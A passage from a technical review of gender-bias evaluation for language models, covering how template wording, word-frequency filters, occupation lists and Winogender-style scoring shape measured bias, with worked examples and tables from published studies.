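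The largest change was in a test of character traits, not occupations. It used the template "[person] is [trait]", with a gendered word in place of [person]. Seshadri and colleagues scored each trait with the correction from Kurita and colleagues, which subtracts the gender lean measured when the trait is hidden. They then calculated the share of traits that leaned male.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
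|---|---|---|
| [person] is [trait] | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [person] was [trait] | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [person] can be described as [trait] | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| average of all four edits | 52.50% | 55.27% |

The other two edits were "tends to be" and "is prone to being". A tester would conclude that the model associates most traits with women if they used the original template, and with men if they used the past-tense version.

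The size of the change is surprising because the correction should have removed the template's own lean. One possible reason is that the baseline changes meaning along with the template. With the trait hidden, "She was ___" can continue with "born", "killed" or "late", while "She can be described as ___" allows a narrower set of words. The correction then compares the traits with a different set of words in each template.

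Counting the traits that score above zero also magnifies small shifts. If most traits score between -0.3 and 0, adding 0.3 to every score makes nearly all of them lean male without changing their order. Seshadri and colleagues reported the shares above zero but not the order, so their result shows that a claim such as "most traits lean female" depends on the template, but not that the model ranks the traits differently in the past tense. The edits are also imperfect paraphrases, since "was" describes a different time and "prone to being" usually introduces something bad.

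A second test, which did involve occupations, measured whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another. For example, "An accountant bought a coat" neither implies nor rules out "A woman bought a coat", so the correct answer is "neutral". The bias score is the difference between female and male words in the share of neutral answers. It was -0.114 for the original active sentences and 0.175 for passive ones ("A coat was bought by an accountant"), so the model made more errors for one gender in the active and for the other in the passive. The score averages over all the occupations in the dataset of about two million sentence pairs, so it does not show whether the relative order of occupations such as accountant and nurse changed.

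Results were steadier in a test of whether a model rates the sentiment of a sentence differently for men and women. Of 40 edited templates, 27 led to the same conclusion as the original. In nine, the difference between men and women was no longer significant. In three it became significant, and in one it reversed direction.

Wording still affects recent models, though less dramatically. *BiAxisBias* (2026), which did not test pronouns, asked eight models whether they agreed with a set of statements, using five equivalent versions of the question. At least one version changed the answer in 17.1% of cases, and each model's bias score moved by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. Some of the changes were due to chance, since asking the identical question three times changed 6.3% of answers, compared with an average of 10.5% for any three of the versions.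 A tester who samples answers therefore needs to repeat the identical question before attributing a change to the wording.

A template can also distort a score by stating something that writers usually leave out. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found that models were unusually likely to misread sentences as negative when the template described someone as White. They suspect this happens because ordinary text rarely mentions that a person is White.

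### Sentences without gendered words

If gendered words caused all of a model's preference, removing them should make it disappear. Belem and colleagues removed them in a test of 28 models, using a method called UnStereoEval, which takes its word counts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

The method starts with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

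PMI(w, g) = log( p(w, g) / (p(w) × p(g)) )

Here w is a word, g is a pronoun, and p(w, g) is the probability of finding both within the same stretch of ten words. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Score each word as PMI(w, she) - PMI(w, he). Positive scores mean an association with "she" and negative scores an association with "he".
2. Give each sentence the score of its most strongly gendered word, in whichever direction.
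3. Discard the sentence if the size of this score is above a threshold. Belem and colleagues used 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5.
4. Compare the model's probabilities for the "he" and "she" versions of each remaining sentence. The fairness score is the share of pairs that stay within the 1.65-fold limit for a neutral result.

In the first step, p(w) cancels out, which leaves

word score = log( p(w, she) / p(w, he) ) - log( p(she) / p(he) )

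A word therefore scores zero when its ratio of "she" to "he" matches the ratio in the whole corpus. In the invented corpus below, "he" is three times as common as "she", and the scores use natural logarithms.

| Word | Times near "she" | Times near "he" | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| telephone | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| sewed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.10 |
| steered | 500 | 4,500 | -1.10 |

The filter counts "telephone" as neutral, although the word occurs three times as often near "he" as near "she". The filter removes the associations of particular words but not the general imbalance between the pronouns, so a model that has learned this imbalance may still favour "he" in every sentence that passes the filter.

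Belem and colleagues applied the filter to WinoBias, Winogender and three new sets of sentences, which ChatGPT wrote to include words from a list of 500 with scores near zero. The new sets had limits of 5, 10 and 20 words per sentence. ChatGPT also removed pairs in which either version seemed unlikely, including some that the word scores had missed, such as sentences with the names Brad and John. Six computer science researchers rated samples of the final sentences and, on average, judged 97% of them neutral.

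The fairness range of 9% to 41% comes from the shortest generated sentences, where MPT 30B scored lowest and GPT-J-6B highest. On the Winogender sentences that passed the 0.65 threshold, fairness scores ranged from 2.8% to 43.9%. The fairness standard is strict, because a model that preferred "he" by two to one in every sentence would score zero. Even so, removing gendered words should have raised the scores, but it had little effect.

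| Sentences | Number before filter | Number after (0.65) | Largest rise in fairness | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, up to 5 words | 4,404 | about 3,700 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| WinoBias | 1,586 | 409 | 6.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Winogender | 240 | 107 | 11.8 points | 6.1 points |

The small changes in the first row are unsurprising, since ChatGPT wrote those sentences to be neutral and the filter removed few of them. WinoBias is a better test because it lost three quarters of its sentences. Even there, no model gained more than seven points and some became less fair.

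### The direction depends on the sentences

The fairness score doesn't show which pronoun a model prefers, so Belem and colleagues also subtracted the share of pairs in which a model preferred "he" from the share in which it preferred "she". The table gives this difference in percentage points for six models, using the strictest threshold (0.5). Positive numbers mean the model preferred "she" more often.

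| Model | Up to 5 words | Up to 10 words | Up to 20 words | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | 58 | 37 | 37 | -72 | -57 |
| OLMo-7B | 48 | 39 | 47 | -72 | -67 |
| Pythia 12B | 21 | 18 | 30 | -55 | -46 |
| Llama-2 70B | -27 | -6 | 7 | -65 | -42 |
| OPT 6.7B | -51 | -22 | -3 | -62 | -46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | -52 | -26 | -3 | -63 | -54 |

On the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, all 28 models favoured "he" by at least 40 points. On the generated sentences, the preference reversed to "she" for MPT 30B, OLMo-7B and Pythia 12B, but not for OPT 6.7B or Mixtral.

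Filtering WinoBias made the male preference stronger in 27 of the 28 models. In OPT 125M, for example, it grew from 47 to 66 points. This is probably because the filter removes the jobs most likely to bring out "she" and leaves a list that leans male. The median occupation in WinoBias has a slightly male word score of -0.23, but scores reach 1.44 on the female side.

The position of the pronoun may also explain part of the disagreement. In the shortest generated sentences the pronoun is usually the first word, while in WinoBias and Winogender it typically comes after eight or nine others. When the pronoun comes first, the model has no information about the person yet, so its preference for "He" or "She" as an opening word affects every comparison, and later words can only add to that effect or reduce it. A strong opening preference could decide most of the pairs, whatever the sentences were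 about. This would also explain why the male lean of OPT 6.7B and Mixtral nearly vanishes in longer sentences, where more words can outweigh it. It does not explain why OLMo-7B leans about as strongly towards "she" in the longest sentences as in the shortest.

Belem and colleagues read through the sentences and grouped them by computer, but found no obvious pattern in the models' pronoun preferences. Most models preferred "she" for someone who "hung up the telephone" or "painted a perfect square", and "he" for someone who "wandered until dusk". In a plain-language account of the study, Belem writes that most models also preferred "she" for someone planning an adventurous vacation, and preferred a man as the person affected by a flight cancellation.

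They concluded that the preferences may not be a simple effect of the training data. The evidence counts against strongly gendered single words as the main cause, but the training text could still be responsible in several ways. The sentence score uses only the most gendered word, so a sentence with five words that each lean slightly male can pass the filter even if their combined lean is large. Counting words separately also misses phrases. For example, "perfect" and "square" may each be neutral even if people write about painting perfect squares in a gendered context. Several of the models, including Llama-2 and Mixtral, were also trained on text that may differ from the Pile.

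So a template in an occupation test may not be neutral even if its verbs look neutral and the tester has checked them against word counts.

### Replacing the occupation with "someone"

Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, tried to isolate the effects of the verb and the object. Their dataset, GenderLexicon, contains 837 different sentences like "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by [him/her]". ChatGPT wrote the sentences and three annotators corrected them. A second version replaces the occupation with "someone", so only the verb and the object can suggest a gender.

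In the chef sentence, GPT-2 XL assigned "him" 0.47 of the probability shared by the two pronouns and "her" 0.53. When "someone" replaced "chef", the split was 0.35 to 0.65. The odds of "him" over "her" were therefore about 1.65 times as high with "chef" as with "someone", a difference of 0.50 in log-odds. Over the whole dataset, replacing the occupation with "someone" lowered the share for "him" from 0.51 to 0.40.

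These templates end in "by", so the possessive use of "her", as in "by her mother", may inflate the female share. The second figure therefore isn't clear evidence that the objects and verbs have a female association. BERT's input shows that the sentence ends right after the blank, which rules out the possessive, and its share for "him" was much higher, at 0.67. That difference is consistent with the grammatical explanation, though BERT and GPT-2 XL differ in many other ways.

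The choice of "someone" matters as well. Sabir and Sharma repeated the test on GPT-J-6B with "person" in the same position.

| Subject of the sentence | "him" | "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| "Someone" | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| "Person" | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The occupations move the model towards "him" compared with "someone", but towards "her" compared with "person". The sentences are otherwise the same, so the direction of the shift depends on the baseline word, and this test cannot show whether naming a job makes a sentence more male or more female on average.

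To score objects and verbs separately, Sabir and Sharma adjusted the model's probabilities with word embeddings from other sources:

score = P(pronoun | preceding words)^(1 - similarity)

The similarity is between the pronoun and the chosen word, such as "recipe" or "crafted". Because probabilities are below 1, a higher similarity raises the score. They concluded that objects lean towards "her" and verbs towards "him". The result for objects is fairly consistent, since the share for "him" was between 0.36 and 0.47 with all five sets of embeddings. For verbs, the share ranged from 0.46 to 0.55 and was above 0.5 with only three of the five sets. In the "someone" sentences, the verb scores leaned towards "her" with every set.

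The adjustment comes from a source separate from the language model, so these scores do not measure what the verb does inside the model. The adjustment also has more effect when a pronoun is unlikely. If "him" and "her" each have a probability of 0.02, a difference of 0.05 in similarity changes the log-odds by about 0.20, but if each has a probability of 0.4, the same difference changes the log-odds by less than 0.05.

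Removing the job title also leaves much of the information about the job in the sentence. A recipe suggests a cook whether the sentence begins with "The chef" or "Someone", and Wikipedia's description of a silversmith still described one without the title. A more direct test would keep the chef and the recipe, replace "crafted" with "reviewed" or "stolen", and compare the he-she log-odds. Repeating this with other jobs would show whether changing the verb shifts the log-odds by the same amount for each job.

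## How the list of occupations shapes the result

Even if every sentence in a test were neutral, the overall score would still depend on which jobs the tester included. The same model can seem to lean towards men when tested on plumbers, roofers and electricians, and towards women when tested on nurses and receptionists. Kurita and colleagues found that 88.5% of job titles leaned male in BERT, but they used a list of highly paid public employees, which probably contains more male-dominated jobs than a list of the lowest-paid employees would.

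### How jobs get onto the list

Many testers start from labour statistics. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, took US figures for 2019, kept occupations with more than 50,000 workers, and picked three groups of 20. The examples below come from the full list in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023), which reused the dataset.

| Group | Share of women | Examples |
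|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 0.7% to 3.3% | roofer, plumber, bus mechanic, firefighter |
| Balanced | 48.5% to 53.3% | judge, bartender, photographer, mail sorter |
| Female-dominated | 88.3% to 98.7% | secretary, dental hygienist, paralegal, housekeeper |

Using the extremes makes an association easier to detect, but it leaves out jobs that fall between the groups. A job with 30% women belongs to none of the three, so the test can't show whether the model places it between the plumber and the judge. The balanced group works as a check, because a model that reflected only the labour statistics should favour neither gender for those jobs.

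Statistical categories also make awkward job titles. Bartl and colleagues shortened "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" to "bookkeeper", which attaches the percentage for three kinds of clerk to one of them. Their male-dominated group includes "taper", a worker who seals the joints between plasterboard sheets, but the word probably appears far more often in BERT's training data in the sense of narrowing to a point. The scores for "taper" did not follow the pattern of the other male-dominated jobs. Titles such as "electrical assembler" and "director of religious activities" made words for men less likely, perhaps only because the titles are rare.

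Long titles cause another problem. To measure the baseline, Bartl and colleagues hid each token of the title separately, so "medical records technician" became three blanks and "plumber" would become one if BERT stores it as a single token. The number of blanks gives the model information about the missing title. The correction therefore subtracts the same baseline from two jobs in the same template only if their titles have the same number of tokens.

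German job titles usually show the worker's gender. When Bartl and colleagues matched the titles to the gender of the person in the sentence, all three groups of occupations scored almost the same, at about 2.1 for women and 1.4 for men. The scores mostly reflected grammatical agreement.

Other testers choose jobs by how people perceive them. Kotek and colleagues used studies in which English speakers had rated how male or female each job seemed. They expected a model's training text to reflect such beliefs more closely than it reflects official statistics. A score based on these ratings can show whether a model shares the raters' stereotypes, though another group might rate the jobs differently.

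A tester can also choose the occupation titles that occur most often in a collection of text. This avoids titles that are rare in the model's training data, but the score then reflects the jobs people write about, which aren't necessarily the jobs most people do. Choosing by frequency also doesn't balance the list between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

Many researchers reuse an existing list. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists, on occupations and many other subjects, from 18 well-known papers on measuring bias. Seven papers took words from a body of text, seven reused earlier lists, two used population data and two used crowd workers. Some combined several methods. Antoniak and Mimno warn that US population data may not suit text by writers from elsewhere, and that crowd workers can build their own stereotypes into a list. They also found that researchers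 often gave no reason for their choice of words.

### Statistics and stereotypes

A model's predictions can match labour statistics, people's stereotypes, or both. These cases are hard to tell apart because the stereotypes partly reflect the statistics. The two give the same prediction for a secretary or a plumber, so only occupations where they differ can show which one the model matches.

Women hold at least 88% of the jobs in the female-dominated group used by Bartl and colleagues. BERT associated housekeepers, nurses, receptionists and secretaries very strongly with women, but showed little association with either gender for paralegals, billing clerks, dental hygienists and speech-language pathologists. Among the balanced jobs, it associated crossing guards, lifeguards and medical scientists more with men. Employment statistics alone would not predict this pattern. Stereotypes might,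 but Bartl and colleagues had no stereotype ratings for these jobs, and the rarity of some titles could also contribute.

Kotek and colleagues compared both explanations. They ranked their 30 jobs by how often four models took "he" or "she" to refer to the person with that job. They then used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with human ratings and with US labour statistics.

| Pronoun | Agreement with ratings | Agreement with labour statistics |
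|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| "she" | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Kotek and colleagues concluded that the models follow people's beliefs more closely than the facts. The evidence is fairly weak. The difference is only 0.03 for "she", and even the difference of 0.17 for "he" is uncertain with only 30 jobs. They also used the ratings to choose the jobs, which may favour the ratings in the comparison.

They also concluded that the models exaggerate stereotypes about women, choosing stereotypically female jobs for "she" more often than the ratings or statistics suggest. This is harder to establish, because the models were choosing between two jobs. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and that the nurse and the doctor are equally likely to be late. If "she" was late, the chance that she is the nurse is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. A model that chose the nurse 90% of the time would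 match the share of women in nursing but exceed the 69% that the statistics imply for this sentence. To show exaggeration, a tester has to account for both jobs.

### One model, several averages

The three groups from Bartl and colleagues also show how much the mix of jobs can change an overall score. The test used 18 words for people, such as "he" and "my mother", in five templates, including "[person] works as a [occupation]" and "[person] wants to become a [occupation]". The score is the average corrected association with words for men minus the average for words for women, so a positive score means a stronger association with words for men.

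Shrestha and colleagues later re-estimated the scores with a statistical model that allows for variation between templates and jobs and gives more weight to sentences to which BERT assigns a higher probability. They also calculated how much of the variation in scores within each group was explained by the gender of the person word.

| Group | Original score | New estimate | Variation explained by gender |
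|---|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | -1.18 | -0.83 | 24% |
| Balanced | 0.40 | 0.41 | 13% |
| Male-dominated | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |

A score of 1.00 means that words for men, relative to words for women, were about 2.7 times as likely when the job was named as when it was hidden. A score of -0.83 means that naming the job made words for women about 2.3 times as likely, relative to words for men.

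If a tester gives the groups equal weight, the new estimates average (-0.83 + 0.41 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.19, a slight male lean. Other lists would give very different averages:

| Groups in the list | Average score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.19 |
| Balanced and male-dominated | 0.71 |
| Balanced and female-dominated | -0.21 |
| Male-dominated and female-dominated | 0.09 |

Every row uses the same model and templates. If about 55% of the jobs on the list were female-dominated and 45% male-dominated, the average would be almost exactly zero, and a tester who reported only the average might conclude that BERT has no gender bias.

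The differences between the groups are much better evidence of stereotyping. All 60 jobs appeared in the same five templates, so a template effect shared by every job could move a group's scores across zero but could not create the gap of 1.83 between the female-dominated and male-dominated jobs. Different baselines for long and short titles could distort this gap, but both groups contain long and short titles. The gap is therefore good evidence of an occupation effect in these sentences, though it could be larger or smaller in others if the effect of the occupation depends on the sentence.

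The choice of zero point affects which group seems more strongly gendered. The male-dominated jobs are further from the baseline with the job hidden. But relative to the balanced group, the male-dominated jobs are 0.59 higher and the female-dominated jobs are 1.24 lower, so the female-dominated jobs seem about twice as strongly gendered.

Bartl and colleagues took the male lean of the balanced jobs as a sign that BERT treats workers as men unless women typically do the job. But the lean may not be specific to work. Shrestha and colleagues also re-estimated a score for 104 nouns, including jobs and words such as "customer" and "victim", and got 0.40, almost the same as for the balanced jobs. That test used other templates and a different version of BERT, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with a general male lean that extends to people outside work.

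Even a group average can hide large differences between jobs. The gender of the person word explained only 24% of the variation among female-dominated jobs, compared with 50% among male-dominated ones. One likely reason is that the female-dominated group includes both secretaries, whom BERT strongly associated with women, and paralegals, whom it hardly associated with either gender. Replacing the secretaries with more paralegals would weaken the measured stereotype without changing the share of women in the group much.

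### Drawing the list again

Changes to the list can alter the result even when no whole group is left out. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of random changes to a list of 164 occupations, such as accountant, firefighter and tutor. They used the same kind of inference test as Seshadri and colleagues. The score is the share of sentence pairs a model correctly labels as neutral, so a higher score means less measured bias.

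Each trial used a random 10% of the occupations to rebuild the dataset and test five models. After 100 trials, the procedure was repeated with 25% and 50% of the list. With the full list, DistilRoBERTa scored 51.3%, ALBERT 44.8% and an older model based on ELMo 41.6%. With 10% of the list, about 16 jobs, the three models' score ranges overlapped substantially. Some overlap remained with 25% and 50%, though the scores varied less.

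Selvam and colleagues treat this overlap as a sign that the ranking of the models depends on the list. That is plausible, but overlapping ranges don't show how often two models change places. If one list gives two models 52% and 49%, and another gives them 38% and 35%, their ranges overlap but the first model scores higher both times. Because every model was tested on the same lists, counting the reversals would show whether the ranking depends on the list.

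Longer lists give steadier scores. If the scores for individual jobs have a standard deviation of s, the average over n randomly chosen jobs has a standard deviation of about s/√n. The standard deviation of the average is smaller when the tester draws the jobs from a short fixed list, because the samples then share many jobs. For example, two random halves of a list of 164 jobs share 41 on average. The table shows how much this matters, using an invented standard deviation of 20 points between jobs.

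| Jobs in each sample | Drawn from the same 164 jobs | Drawn from a very large set of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 41 | 2.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 82 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |

The experiment may therefore understate how much the scores would change if another researcher wrote a new list. The original 164 jobs are also only one possible selection, and resampling them cannot show the effect of jobs missing from the list.

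These results don't directly measure changes in stereotyping, because the score combines sentences about men and women. A model can lose points by wrongly judging that a doctor must be a man, that a doctor must be a woman, or that neither is possible. Some job titles may simply make the inference harder. To study stereotypes, a tester would need to recalculate the difference in score between sentences about men and sentences about women for each random list.

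Antoniak and Mimno found similar instability in word embeddings. They took several word lists that earlier papers had used to represent women and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words, both in reviews of romance novels and in reviews of history books and biographies. The two kinds of review gave about the same result with some lists and clearly different results with others. One list included "woman", "girl" and "she", and another included "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "socialite". The second list represents social roles as much as women, so it is unsurprising that the two lists gave different results. This was not a pronoun test, but it shows how a word list can change the concept a tester is measuring.

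The effect of the list can also depend on the template. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) made 20 random lists, each with 10 stereotypically male and 10 stereotypically female professions. They measured BERT's bias on each list in 11 templates, using embeddings rather than pronoun probabilities. If the templates measured the same thing, a list that scored high in one should also score high in the others. When they used an embedding of the whole sentence, the correlations between templates ranged from -0.57 to 0.78. Even the scores from "There is the [occupation]" and "The [occupation] is there", which contain the same words, did not agree closely.

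With an embedding of only the word in the slot, many of the correlations were much stronger, up to 0.97, so part of the disagreement came from the method of measurement. The test was also severe, because every list had the same number of male and female professions. All 20 lists contained the large difference between the two groups, and only the smaller differences within each group could change the ranking. Delobelle and colleagues give good reason to distrust a ranking of similar lists, but their result is compatible with a clear difference between nurses and plumbers in every template.

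### An even split can hide a stereotype

Including equal numbers of male-dominated and female-dominated jobs doesn't solve the problem of the average. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) used 40 of each to test 22 models, some as late as May 2025. They had the models continue sentences such as "My friend is a surgeon" and counted the pronouns in the continuations.

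Across all 80 jobs, Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash used "he" and "she" about equally, which Shan and colleagues described as a sign of some progress. But a model that used "she" for every female-dominated job and "he" for every male-dominated one would also produce an even split.

The results for the two groups suggest that Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to doing this. Shan and colleagues report more than 45% "she" and less than 4% "he" for the female-dominated jobs. These are probably percentages of all the continuations, including those for male-dominated jobs, because otherwise "they" would have to make up most of the rest, and it rarely exceeded 10%. If so, each group accounts for at most 50%, and Gemini used "she" for at least 90% of the female-dominated jobs. On the same reading, GPT-4 used "he" for about 96% of the male-dominated ones.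 Shan and colleagues found the same general pattern in almost all the models.

Their fairness score for occupations doesn't isolate this pattern either. It measures how evenly a model spreads its answers for each job across the possible pronouns, excluding "they". A model that always writes "he", one that always writes "she", and one that perfectly follows the stereotypes all use a single pronoun per job, so all three receive the same low score.

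Claude used "she" in 72% of all continuations. Female-dominated jobs made up half of the list, so even if Claude used "she" for all of them, it must also have used "she" in about 44% of the continuations for male-dominated jobs. A general preference for "she" could produce the same total with no stereotype. Only the difference between the rates for the two groups can distinguish a stereotype from a general preference.

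Shan and colleagues used only one template for occupations, so their results cannot show whether the difference between the groups holds in other sentences. Some entries in their list read more like statistical categories than jobs, as in "My friend is a healthcare support occupation". Still, the overall pattern matches the stories that Chen and colleagues collected, in which newer models wrote mostly about women but kept the familiar order of occupations.

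## When a wrong coreference answer is not a stereotype

A coreference question has a right answer, whereas a model can continue "My friend is a surgeon" with either "he" or "she" without making an error. The model must therefore be able to interpret the sentence before its answer can show whether it stereotypes surgeons. A wrong answer may come from an occupational stereotype, but it may also come from misreading the sentence, favoring the nearer noun, or not attempting the question. The usual Winogender score can count all of these errors as gender bias.

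### What the mismatch score counts

In a Winogender item, the model must decide whether a pronoun refers to the worker or to the other person in the sentence. In a shortened version of one item, "The engineer informed the client that he would need to pay on time", the correct answer is the client. The mismatch score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model changes its answer when "she" replaces "he".

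The score doesn't depend on whether either answer was right. A model that always picks the first person in the sentence never changes its answer, so it scores zero, which looks like no bias. Linking "he" to the nurse and "she" to the patient also counts the same as the reverse. If the tester samples one answer per sentence, chance can add mismatches too. A model that picks the engineer 90% of the time, whatever the pronoun, will give different answers in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs.

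The rest of the sentence also affects whether a gender association changes the answer. In the invented example below, the model picks the engineer when the log-odds of "engineer" over "client" are above zero. "He" adds 0.5 to the log-odds and "she" subtracts 0.5.

| Version | Log-odds from the sentence | With "he" | With "she" | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.3 | 0.8, engineer | -0.2, client | yes |
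| clause added after "engineer" | -0.7 | -0.2, client | -1.2, client | no |
| "warned" instead of "informed" | 1.0 | 1.5, engineer | 0.5, engineer | no |

The clause puts the engineer further from the pronoun, which affects a model that tends to choose the nearer noun. The new verb makes this model more likely to choose the subject. Changing the pronoun shifts the log-odds by 1.0 in all three versions but changes the answer only in the first, where the two answers were almost equally likely.

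That shift may be unrelated to engineers. Selvam and colleagues suggest that a model might tend to link "she" to a nearby person, or "he" to the object of "warned", which would produce the same mismatch if a nurse replaced the engineer. Winogender gives each occupation its own sentences, so a tester would have to write new items to check this.

### Do the mismatches follow the stereotype?

Rudinger and colleagues checked the direction of the errors separately. They called a sentence a "gotcha" if the right answer goes against employment statistics. In one gotcha, a librarian helps a child choose a book "because he liked to encourage reading", although most librarians are women. Each template is a gotcha with one pronoun and an ordinary sentence with the other, so averaging their results over "he" and "she" compares accuracy on gotchas and ordinary sentences using the same templates.

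| System | Ordinary sentences | Gotchas | Difference | Mismatch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 45% | 24% | 21 points | 68% |
| Statistical | 56% | 43% | 13 points | 28% |
| Neural | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 13% |

All three systems did worse on the gotchas, which is good evidence of stereotyping, but the differences are smaller than the mismatch scores. If every mismatched pair from the neural system contained one right answer and one wrong one, about four fifths of the mismatches followed the employment figures and the rest went against them. The systems also got about half of the ordinary sentences wrong, so many of their errors had other causes.

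The results for individual jobs are less reliable because each job has only four he-she pairs. For the neural system, the correlation between a job's score and the share of women in it was 0.31, so the employment figures explained only about 10% of the variation between jobs. The systems also have to choose one person for each pronoun, which exaggerates differences. Women held 38.5% of US management jobs, but none of the three systems ever identified a manager as female.

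Researchers still use the gotcha comparison. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) uses it to check whether removing internal features from a model reduces stereotyping specifically or changes the model's general ability to resolve pronouns.

### Rewording the Winogender sentences

Selvam and colleagues changed the sentences in ways that should not affect the answer. They inserted one of five clauses, such as "who just returned from the beach", after the occupation or after the participant (the other person). They also added one of 33 adjectives to either person, before the noun ("the cruel engineer") or in a clause after it ("the engineer, who was cruel"). Finally, they went through all 120 templates by hand and replaced words with near-synonyms, such as "amazing" for "stellar".

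The tests covered two coreference systems, one built on SpanBERT and one on Longformer, and three sizes of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. The table gives the mismatch scores in percent.

| Version | SpanBERT | Longformer | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.83 | 9.16 | 5.83 | 16.66 | 15.41 |
| Clause after occupation | 4.50 | 10.08 | 5.50 | 14.75 | 23.50 |
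| Clause after participant | 10.33 | 8.83 | 8.00 | 15.00 | 15.75 |
| Adjective before occupation | 8.22 | 6.87 | 5.34 | 16.12 | 17.31 |
| Adjective after occupation | 4.92 | 9.75 | 5.37 | 15.57 | 25.45 |
| Adjective before participant | 5.97 | 10.77 | 5.69 | 13.84 | 18.52 |
| Adjective after participant | 8.48 | 11.69 | 7.49 | 15.91 | 18.17 |
| Synonyms | 7.92 | 12.08 | 7.50 | 17.92 | 15.83 |

The score of UnifiedQA large changed the most, rising by ten points when the adjective came in a clause after the occupation but by only two when the same adjectives came before it. The position of the extra words therefore seems to matter more than their meaning. The effect also depends on the model, since adding a clause after the occupation slightly lowered SpanBERT's score.

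Selvam and colleagues concluded that the ranking of models by bias depends on the wording. This is true for models with similar scores. SpanBERT ties for the lowest score on the original sentences but comes third in two of the seven reworded versions, and UnifiedQA large overtakes UnifiedQA base in six of the seven. But the large difference between the two UnifiedQA models and the other three remains in every version. The lowest UnifiedQA score is 13.84, and the highest score among the other models is 12.08.

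Some of the smaller changes involve very few sentences. Winogender has 240 he-she pairs, so SpanBERT's rise from 5.83 to 7.92 with synonyms amounts to five pairs. The adjectives may also affect the answer, since some, such as "beautiful", "gentle", "strong" and "aggressive", may have gender associations.

Selvam and colleagues point out that developers use Winogender to compare models. In these comparisons, a low bias score counts in a model's favor, although Rudinger and colleagues warned that the test cannot prove the absence of bias. The rewordings also make a high score harder to interpret, because part of it may reflect how a model handles clauses and verbs.

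### Repairing the templates

Some of the original templates are faulty. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, inspected all 120 and judged 58% free of the problems on their list, which ranged from typing errors to wrong or ambiguous answers. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still describes Winogender as an "exceptionally clean test bed", largely because the right answers come from the templates rather than annotators. This avoids annotator bias but doesn't ensure that the sentences are well matched.

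Gautam, Steuer and colleagues built *WinoPron* to fix three main faults:

- **Uneven grammatical cases.** Winogender has 89 templates for subject pronouns ("he"), 4 for object pronouns ("him") and 27 for possessives ("his"), but the scoring treats them all alike.
- **Pairs that aren't parallel.** In one sentence a counselor tells a patient about a duty to report certain issues, and in the other a patient tells a counselor about past substance abuse. In both, the pronoun refers to the person named first, so a model that always picks the first person gets both right.
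- **Templates that don't fit "they".** The tester has to alter 17% of them, for example by changing "was" to "were", so the sentences no longer differ only in the pronoun.

WinoPron has 360 templates, two for each of 60 occupations in each of three grammatical cases. The two templates in a pair have the same wording through the pronoun and differ only after it. For example, "The counselor informed the patient that his" continues with either "qualifications were in psychology", where "his" refers to the counselor, or a statement about insurance covering the sessions, where it refers to the patient. A model that always picks the first person mentioned therefore gets one of the two right. Each template works with "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newly coined gender-neutral pronoun, which gives 1,440 sentences. An annotator who had not written the templates found a single, correct answer in 98.2%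 of them.

All nine systems scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of 10 F1 points. The table shows five of them. The last column gives their scores on only the WinoPron sentences with subject pronouns.

| System | Winogender | WinoPron | WinoPron, subject pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 85.5 | 64.4 | 73.5 |
| SpanBERT-base | 71.8 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| SpanBERT-large | 82.0 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
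| FLAN-T5-small | 52.2 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | 97.5 | 88.8 | 96.7 |

Most of the fall comes from the new mix of grammatical cases. With subject pronouns alone, the average fall across the nine systems is about 4 points, and for FLAN-T5-xxl it is less than 1. Object pronouns were harder for every system, perhaps partly because "him" is about half as common as "he" or "his" in training text. Adding "xe" also contributes to the fall, especially for LingMess, which had an F1 of 8.5 on that pronoun. The 10-point fall therefore doesn't measure how much the faulty templates had inflated earlier scores.

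The parallel pairs also show how often the end of the sentence has no effect on a model's answer. SpanBERT-base answered 61% of the individual sentences correctly but got both sentences of a pair right only 24% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. These figures imply that it picked the same person in both sentences for nearly three quarters of the pairs. If it also picks that person whatever the pronoun, the mismatch score will record no bias.

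### Counting a failure only after a success

Gautam, Steuer and colleagues used the pairs to separate bias from a general inability to answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the template pairs in which the model links each pronoun to one of the two people, rightly or wrongly. This removes cases where it did not attempt the task.
2. Of these, keep the pairs in which the model gets both sentences right with at least one pronoun. This shows that it can use the endings to tell the two people apart.
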